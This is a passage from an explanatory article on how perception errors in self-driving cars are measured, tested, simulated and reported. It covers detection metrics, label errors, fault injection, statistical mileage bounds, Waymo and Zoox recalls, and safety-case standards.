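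On the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The scores can still overstate the danger, because the filter that selects objects that could collide with the car ignores lanes. For example, a parked car in the next lane passes the filter, and if the detector keeps missing it until it is 20 metres away, the score reaches the cap. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to sort through errors but say that the metrics can't replace closed-loop tests.

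*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) changes how average precision (AP) is calculated. Its version leaves out hidden objects and rejects any detection that places an object's nearest surface more than half a metre farther away than it really is, because that error makes the car brake late.

A more direct method runs a planner twice, once on the detections and once on the ground truth, and compares the two paths. The result depends on the planner as well as the detector. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners drove for 16 simulated seconds at a time with the true objects as input. One succeeded in 89.7 percent of the events and the other in 56.8 percent, so a poor result with the second planner is weak evidence about perception. Many errors also have no effect on the plan. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a detector that uses little compute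 with one that uses more in 1,440 recorded situations, and the choice affected one planner's collision score in 24 of them. A developer therefore needs many recordings to find the few errors that matter.

### Errors in the labels

All these scores treat the labels as ground truth, but people draw the labels and sometimes overlook objects. If a pedestrian has no label, the scoring program counts a correct detection of her as a false positive. If the detector misses her too, the program records no error.

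In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object's class. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 percent, from 39,597 to 63,348. The increase overstates the labelling mistakes, because KITTI's makers left objects unlabelled in regions they had marked "don't care". If only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on are counted, KITTI is missing 961 boxes, equal to 2.4 percent of the original number.

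The ranking of detectors hardly changed with the new labels, so a developer can still use the old ones to choose between two detectors. The old labels are less reliable for measuring absolute performance. A requirement to find 99 percent of nearby pedestrians allows a miss rate of 1 percent, so a dataset with no labels for 2 percent of its larger objects can't confirm that a detector meets the requirement, especially if the detector learned from labels with the same gaps.

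Automatic searches find only some label errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that the search methods it tested failed to detect up to 66 percent of the label errors. Labels can be missing even for objects that are close to the vehicle and clearly visible. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, many of them involving such objects. Its software, which compares observations along whole tracks, also found a motorcycle near the car that a company's internal audit had overlooked. The offline windows described earlier can similarly suggest missing labels.

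### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing needs no labels in principle. The developer changes an input $x$ by a transformation $\tau$ that should leave the answer alone, such as adding light rain, and checks whether

$$f(\tau(x))=f(x).$$

If the change should alter the answer in a known way, the test becomes $f(\tau(x))=\tau(f(x))$. For instance, if the developer pastes a pedestrian into a street scene, the detector should report everything it reported before, plus the added pedestrian. If it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

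Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, applied this to traffic lights, with four detectors and two datasets. Their 12 transformations fall into three groups:

- Weather: rain, snow, fog and lens flare.
- Camera: overexposure, underexposure and motion blur.
- Traffic lights: changing their colour, moving, adding, rotating or scaling them.

To change a light from red to green, the program cuts it out, recolours it, flips it upside down so the lit bulb is in the right place, and pastes it back. The expected state changes to match. On the transformed test images, the detectors' mAP fell by 39.8 percent. After Lu and colleagues added transformed images to the training data, mAP on the transformed test images rose by 67.5 percent. If these averages can be multiplied, the gain roughly cancels the fall, since $0.602\times1.675\approx1.01$.

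The fall shows that the detectors were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. It is less certain how much of the fall would occur in real rain or fog. People who inspected the generated images judged 27.9 percent of them unnatural, although these images had little effect on the results. The detectors were also retrained on the same 12 transformations that the test used, so the recovery may not carry over to other disturbances. Lu and colleagues compared mAP over whole sets of images, which still required the original labels.

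A metamorphic relation can itself be wrong. If the added fog is thick enough to hide the traffic light, a detector that stops reporting the light is correct, but the test raises a false alarm. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and in its evaluation, three experts judged whether each relation matched its rule. A metamorphic test can also miss errors that occur both before and after the change. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a carnival costume both in sunshine and in added rain, the outputs agree and the test passes.

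### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests the monitors as well as the detector. The developer removes, delays or corrupts data at a known moment and looks for cases where the environment model is wrong but no monitor raises an alarm. For example, Bansal and colleagues deleted a vehicle from Apollo's output to test their safety layer.

Testing with delayed lidar data that keeps its original timestamp does not show how the system handles delayed data with a new timestamp. If data arrives 0.2 seconds late with its original timestamp, the fusion software can correct for the delay or reject the data. If the fault also gives the data a new timestamp, the message looks normal, and a car travelling at 20 m/s places a stationary vehicle ahead 4 metres too far away.

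*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit that simulates many physical faults. Some of them don't change the number of lidar points, so a monitor that only counts points would miss them. A crooked mounting rotates the whole point cloud, and thermal expansion shifts the measured ranges, by 10 centimetres in one example.

To test a whole vehicle, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of corruption to recorded sensor data, then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. Results on the recording poorly predicted how the car would perform. One way of thinning the lidar cloud preserved an average of 97 percent of detections on the recording, yet the car collided at two of three strengths. Another preserved only 74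 percent, but the car completed the route even at the highest strength.

During the drives, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the object list and reappeared. The researchers suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a path, although the car still detected nearby vehicles in at least 94 percent of frames in the successful runs. That would fit the earlier point about persistent misses. But the 119 drives were spread over dozens of settings, so the results could be due to chance. The lidar software was also a hand-built clustering program, and the camera network output only steering commands, so the experiment doesn't measure how a learned object detector would react.

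### Rendered and generated sensor data

A simulator can include a child running in front of a car travelling at 20 km/h, which would be too dangerous in a street test, and it provides the child's position. It may render camera images and lidar echoes from a 3D model of the street or produce them with a generative network. The real perception software then processes this artificial data.

Tests in simulation are reliable only to the extent that the simulated data resembles real data. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, while one with artefacts that confuse the detector creates false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults the car doesn't have. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 76 percent tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only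 61 studies used metrics from more than one family, such as sensor data and driving behaviour together.

One way to check a simulation is to run the same software on paired real and simulated data and see whether the results agree. *SaLF* (2025) did this for 187 highway sequences, comparing detections, predicted movements and planned paths. A useful simulation must produce such agreement, but a network can give the same answer on both kinds of data for different reasons. For example, a steering network might follow the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky of the generated one. The test would then reveal little about what happens when real lane markings fade.

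Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured this. They took real KITTI scenes and matching synthetic ones from ten image generators, and ran three fixed networks on both. One network predicts a steering angle, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, the experiment had three steps:

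1. An optimiser searched for a small change to the pixels that moved the network's output by a set amount, 0.1, or at least 80 percent of that.
2. The size of the change at each pixel gave a map of the evidence on which the output depended.
3. A program compared the maps for the real and the synthetic image, averaged over a coarse grid.

For all three networks, similar outputs and similar appearance were each at most a weak and inconsistent sign of similar maps. As a control, the researchers built a case with a known difference in evidence, which showed up in the maps but not in the comparison of outputs.

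This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't accept a generator on matching outputs alone, but it is a weaker measure of how often simulated tests mislead. Safaei and colleagues call the method a diagnostic because the maps are noisy and depend on the optimiser's settings. With only ten generators ranked, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. None of the three networks detects pedestrians, and the study didn't test whether a difference in evidence leads to different failures on the road.

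### Simulating only the output

Perception error models, such as the one that Piazzoni and colleagues put in place of Apollo's perception module, avoid artificial images altogether. If $S$ turns the true scene $W$ into sensor data and $P$ is the perception software, such a model approximates both steps at once:

$$\text{PEM}(W)\approx P(S(W)).$$

A perception error model replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulator. It deletes, shifts or adds objects at random, usually with probabilities fitted to recorded errors. This takes much less computing power than simulating the sensors, so a developer can simulate far more drives. *PEM* used models fitted to nuScenes to compare camera, lidar and combined setups in a simulator, and the simulated drives exposed limitations in the usual detection metrics.

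The method tests how the planner copes with known kinds of error and can't discover new ones. If the recordings contain no one in a carnival costume, a model fitted to them can't show that the detector misses such people more often than others. The model's error probabilities may also be wrong for a new place. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* fitted a model to 46,469 objects from KITTI and used it to predict how many more objects a full detector would find than one that uses less compute. The predicted difference in recall was 0.34, but the actual difference was only 0.12 on the scenes tested. The model therefore also overestimated how much the choice of detector mattered to the planners.

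A developer can combine the two kinds of simulation, using error models to find out which errors are dangerous and rendered scenes to see whether the real detector makes them.

### Searching for failures

Random simulated drives rarely end in a collision if the planner is good, so search methods steer the simulation towards failure. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) explains that these methods may look for any failure, look for the most likely failures, or estimate the probability of failure. Some bizarre situation will always make a car in a city crash, so finding a failure means little by itself.

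Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, in a study by Stanford and the company Torc Robotics. In the simulated scene, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the software adds an error to the car's perceived position. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation along the road of

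$$\sigma_x=0.02\,x+1\ \text{metres},$$

where $x$ is the distance, so it is 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose perception errors. The agent loses points for runs without a collision and for improbable errors, so it should learn the most likely way to cause a crash. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) generates many error sequences, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, and repeats.

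| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The planner, the scene and the error distribution were the same in all three rows, so the 94.6 percent measures how well the agent had learned to cause crashes, not the truck's crash rate. The random runs are better evidence of that rate. Zero collisions in 2,000 independent runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent. The log-likelihoods suggest that AST's errors were far less probable than those of DiFS, although runs of different lengths aren't strictly comparable. AST also tended to find variations of one failure, while DiFS found a wider range.

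Testing gives a developer a list of weaknesses to fix. Braking at no more than 7 m/s² would have avoided five of the nine DiFS collisions, which suggests the planner was at fault in those five, but it would not have avoided the other four. Among the AST collisions, Warner and colleagues identified three typical patterns of error, and errors along the road mattered more than errors to the side.

The search covers only the kinds of error the researchers allowed. It included no missed objects, because the simulated truck always detected the other car. The likelihood also treats errors at successive time steps as independent, so it probably understates how common long runs of similar errors are.

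### From failures found to a failure rate

Importance sampling can turn a biased set of tests into an estimate of frequency. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the developer draws test cases from a distribution in which the rare event is common. Each failure then gets a weight that undoes the bias. If case $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate from $N$ runs is

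$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{\text{failures}}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van into low sun in one of every 100,000 approaches to a parked van. A developer simulates 10,000 approaches and includes this event in half of them. The car hits her in 50 of those 5,000 runs and has no collision in the other 5,000. The developer weights each collision by the event's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$, and estimates one collision in 10 million approaches.

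That estimate is reassuring only if the ordinary approaches are safe. Even with no collisions in 5,000 ordinary runs, their collision rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which is 6,000 times the estimate. The developer has measured the danger from low sun far more precisely than the danger from everything else. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the related criticism that search methods usually cover a limited part of the possible failures.

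Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, 10 percent of simulated runs might bring the car within 5 metres of a pedestrian, and 10 percent of new runs continued from those points might bring it within 2 metres. If 10 percent of those end in contact, the probability of contact is $0.1^3=0.001$. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry engineers said they already use similar techniques but still have serious difficulty with scenarios that have many variables.

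### Three hundred million miles

Driving on real roads avoids most of these assumptions but takes an enormous distance. If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $T$ miles is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

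To show that a kind of crash happens less than once per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far. If one such crash occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

Showing that a car is clearly better than human drivers takes even more driving. *SceML* (2021) cites an estimate of almost 8 billion kilometres (5 billion miles). Such estimates vary widely depending on the kind of crash, the human crash rate and the size of the difference the developer wants to prove.

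The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Suppose one version drives 200 million miles without a crash, and a retrained version then drives another 100 million without one. The combined distance meets the 300-million-mile requirement only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Based on its own miles alone, the new version could have a rate of up to three crashes per 100 million miles. Retraining can change a detector's output for almost any image, so the developer needs other evidence, such as repeated tests on old recordings, before counting the earlier miles.

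### What scenario sampling gains and assumes

Most miles are uneventful, so developers concentrate on the situations that could go wrong. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind parked vans once in every 10,000 miles. To keep the resulting crashes below one per 100 million miles, the car can crash in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters. By the same rule of three, about 30,000 simulated encounters without a crash are enough to show this, and a simulator can run them in far less time than a fleet needs to drive 300 million miles.

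How much testing this saves depends on how often the scenario occurs, how realistic the tests are and which variants are chosen. If pedestrians actually step out once in every 2,000 miles, the crash rate could be five times as high. If the simulator reproduces only half of the real failures, the bound doubles. The 30,000 tests must also include children, dark coats and low sun as often as they occur on real streets, or the developer has to correct for the difference.

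*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) models the probability of failure per scenario and concludes that neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always better. One reason to keep driving real miles is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. If an unlisted situation occurs once in 10 million miles and the car always fails in it, that situation alone causes ten crashes per 100 million miles, and the 30,000 tests with vans would not reveal it.

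## Evidence from vehicles on the road and the safety case

Some dangerous situations become known only when a car on a public road encounters them. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that on June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene in Las Vegas. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. Nobody was hurt, but by mid-July Zoox had recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles.

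### How errors come to light

A collision is the most obvious sign of a perception error. Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after minor crashes with gates, chains and other obstacles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). Crashes also led NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility.

A car can hit someone even when its perception works. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit her. If that is right, perception worked. NHTSA is asking instead whether the car was cautious enough for a school neighbourhood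 at drop-off time.

Some errors are discovered without a crash. At the fire scene, a remote Zoox employee had to guide the car backwards. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars passing illegally, and media reports prompted NHTSA's first investigation of that behaviour, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo also found some of these errors itself when fleet monitoring showed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often.

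In each case somebody noticed what the car did. But if the detector misses a pedestrian at the kerb and the car passes her without incident, nobody has a reason to complain or call remote staff. Nobody counts the miss unless someone later runs a better detector over the recording.

Two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations, the company's monitoring records 30, and 12 events appear in both lists. The monitoring caught 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60 percent. If it caught 60 percent of all violations, there were $30/0.6=50$. The two lists contain 38 different events, so about 12 went unrecorded. The estimate is too low if the same events tend to escape both sources, for instance on badly lit streets. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports a looser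 judgement by NHTSA, which thought it very likely that there had been earlier, similar incidents, given the fleet's mileage and the agency's discussions with Waymo.

### Smoke, and a person lying beside the car

Manufacturers file US safety recall reports, and NHTSA publishes them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox writes that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. That wording suggests a perception failure but doesn't establish what went wrong, and Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The car braked hard once it was in the scene, so the software had detected something by then, but Zoox doesn't specify whether it was the smoke or an object behind it. Zoox says the new software "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke, so the old software may have detected the smoke too late, or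 detected it weakly and not treated it as a reason to stop.

An earlier Zoox filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), states more specifically that a car stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. The permanence rule for tracks is meant to catch this kind of perception failure.

### Construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's construction-zone recall of 3,871 cars and describes 13 events. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

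Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the environment model may have been correct and the planner made a bad choice, while in the second the zone was missing from the model. Waymo left the cause field blank for these events too. The remedy doesn't show which problem mattered more, because it improves recognition, changes the priorities and makes the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone.

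The 13 events are also narrower evidence than they appear, because they fell on only three dates. All the cars had the same generation of software, so several probably made the same mistake for the same reason. Unlike human drivers, who differ from one another, a fleet can have a common-cause failure in which every car that reaches a certain arrangement of cones drives through it.

### Hazards that the software had recognised

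Waymo's flooded-road recall is a useful contrast. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to deep water on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected potentially untraversable water and carried on at reduced speed. A monitor that checks for hazards missing from the environment model would not have flagged an error, because the model included the water. The software may still have misjudged the water's depth, but Waymo doesn't discuss this possibility. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood.

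The first explanation for the school-bus violations was also a failure to act correctly. Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing lights, then moved off too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, it sometimes concluded that the waiting car was in the bus's way and should move. The software had the bus in its environment model but made a wrong prediction about it.

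A crash on May 8, 2026, is harder to classify. Police officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped as instructed. Cross traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove forward and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the recall filing. No camera could have detected the officer at that moment, so the car needed to remember that the instruction still applied, much as a tracker has to keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a van. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the software dropped the officer, dropped the instruction, or kept both and overrode them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

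### Checking whether a remedy worked

The developer can replay the recorded failures through the new software to check whether it handles them, and simulate variants to check whether it handles similar cases. After release, the developer can count failures per encounter, which is the strongest evidence of the three but often takes a long time to collect.

School buses are common enough for such a count, since Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week. If there are 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 encounters. Someone would have to find all 30,000 encounters by a method that doesn't depend on the car having recognised the bus, and then check each one.

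Waymo installed its school-bus fix in November 2025 after what it called successful validation. A year later, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period since is close to a year, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply.

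The later incidents may also have a different cause. NHTSA's query is meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until NHTSA or Waymo publishes an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to recognise the flashing lights or recognised them and moved off anyway. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and few school buses run in summer.

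The construction-zone remedy was less successful. Waymo finished installing it on June 29, four days after it began returning to freeways. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. The company filed a new recall on November 19. AutoSpies' account lists eight closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo was still working on the remedy on November 20.

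Before Waymo's robotaxis return to freeways, California wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Tests would have to measure detection and response separately. Otherwise a car that slows down for every cone could pass without recognising that a lane is closed.

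Zoox's remedy is the hardest to verify on the road. Zoox's review found only one event of this kind. The affected software was in use for 83 days, from April 23 to July 15. If such events occurred at a constant rate of one in 83 days, the chance of seeing none in the next 83 days would be

$$e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

even if the new software were no better. It would take about 250 days without an event to bring that chance below 5 percent, and a rate estimated from one event could be wrong by a factor of ten. Zoox has also strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. Fewer cars will now meet smoke, so a quiet year would reveal little about whether they can detect it. Zoox therefore has to rely mostly on replays, simulation and staged tests with real smoke.

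### What companies have to report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use or shortly after. The most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, must be reported within five days. For fully automated vehicles, crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Austin, probably about the collision with the hidden officer. None of the 13 construction-zone events in Waymo's filing involved a reported collision, so a crash-reporting order does little to reveal such events.

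A manufacturer's second duty is to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. If the remedy isn't ready, the company has to describe it later in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after the flood recall. Manufacturers also report how many vehicles have received the remedy. For a fleet that its owner updates wirelessly, that figure soon reaches 100 percent, even if the remedy doesn't work.

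Zoox had a broader duty to report because its vehicles operate under a federal exemption programme. It reported the smoke event to NHTSA within five days, although there was no collision. Federal law does not require companies to prove before release that their perception software is good enough. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA hopes to complete competency standards for autonomous vehicles before the current presidential term ends. California acts through its own permits. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the state restrict part of a fleet's operations, as it did in November.

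The European Union approves automated vehicles before sale. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to notify authorities of serious crashes without delay, report within a month on problems they need to remedy quickly, and submit a report every year. The annual report also covers events without a crash, such as driving outside the ODD and newly discovered scenarios that matter for safety. It would probably include a vehicle driving into smoke it failed to recognise.

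UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, correct the gaps they expose and report critical incidents to the approval authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft includes a safety case and monitoring in service. UN regulations enter into force at least six months after countries receive notice of them, so this one could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026.

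All these rules depend on what the company knows. If nobody there has noticed that the detector misses people in carnival costumes, the company has nothing to report.

### What the standards ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Four documents guide most work on safety cases for learned perception modules.

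| Document | Main concern | Example | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A memory fault changes one of the detector's weights | Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and match the rigour of development to the rating |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a malfunction | The detector runs as designed and misses a pedestrian in smoke | Find the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, and keep looking after release |
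| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data shows nobody lying in the road | Set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and argue that it meets them |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | Nobody has explained why tests by day should apply at night | Write a complete safety case, have it assessed independently, and track indicators that could disprove it |

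Silent perception errors fall mainly under ISO 21448 because they usually occur without a malfunction. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in smoke even when the processor has done every calculation correctly. The same miss would fall under ISO 26262 if a memory fault or a programming mistake had caused it.

Random hardware failures and perception errors require different evidence. ISO 26262 gives target rates for dangerous random hardware failures, as low as one in 100 million hours for the highest safety level. A duplicate processor helps because two chips rarely fail at random at the same moment. A second copy of the network doesn't help when smoke causes the first to miss a pedestrian, because it misses the same pedestrian.

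ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Searching and testing turn unknown hazards into known ones, and changes to the design or the operational design domain make known hazards less dangerous. On June 20, a fire scene hidden by smoke and not yet marked with cones became a known hazard for Zoox. Arguing that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough is harder. UL 4600 calls for the developer to state that argument, name its assumptions and choose measurements that would show if those assumptions are wrong, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

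### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its car will hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van less than once in 100 million miles (an illustrative figure).

| Claim | Evidence before release | Fleet data after release |
|---|---|---|
| This happens at most once in 10,000 miles | Recordings from test drives | Number of such encounters |
| The detector misses her for too long in at most 1 of 500 encounters | Labelled recordings and simulated drives | Misses found by later comparison of recordings |
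| When the detector misses her, a lidar monitor fails to stop the car in at most 1 of 20 cases | Fault injection | Share of those misses in which the monitor raised no alarm |

If the car can stop in time whenever the detector or the monitor works, the expected number of collisions per mile is at most

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{500}\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

The third claim is the weakest. In a fault-injection test, an engineer typically deletes a pedestrian from the object list in an ordinary scene, so the monitor still has good lidar data. Real misses are more common in fog and smoke, which also impair the lidar. Even if every test result is correct, the monitor could fail in half of the real misses instead of one in 20. The car would then hit a pedestrian once in 10 million miles, ten times as often as the developer claimed.

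Fleet data could correct the figure, but slowly. By these numbers, the detector misses such a pedestrian once in 5 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor fails in at most one of 20 misses, the developer needs about 60 misses with no monitor failures. That takes 300 million miles, the same distance the fleet would need to demonstrate the collision rate directly. At 2 million miles a week, the rate NPR gave for Waymo's fleet in late 2025, this would take almost three years, during which the developer would probably retrain the detector many times.

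The sample of misses is also likely to make the monitor look more reliable than it is. One of the easiest ways to find a detector's misses is to check the moments when the monitor raised an alarm, but those are all cases where the monitor worked. If both missed the pedestrian and she stepped back in time, the recording looks like any other drive past a parked van. The developer can avoid this bias by having people label randomly chosen recordings, but at one miss in 5 million miles, even a large sample may contain no misses.
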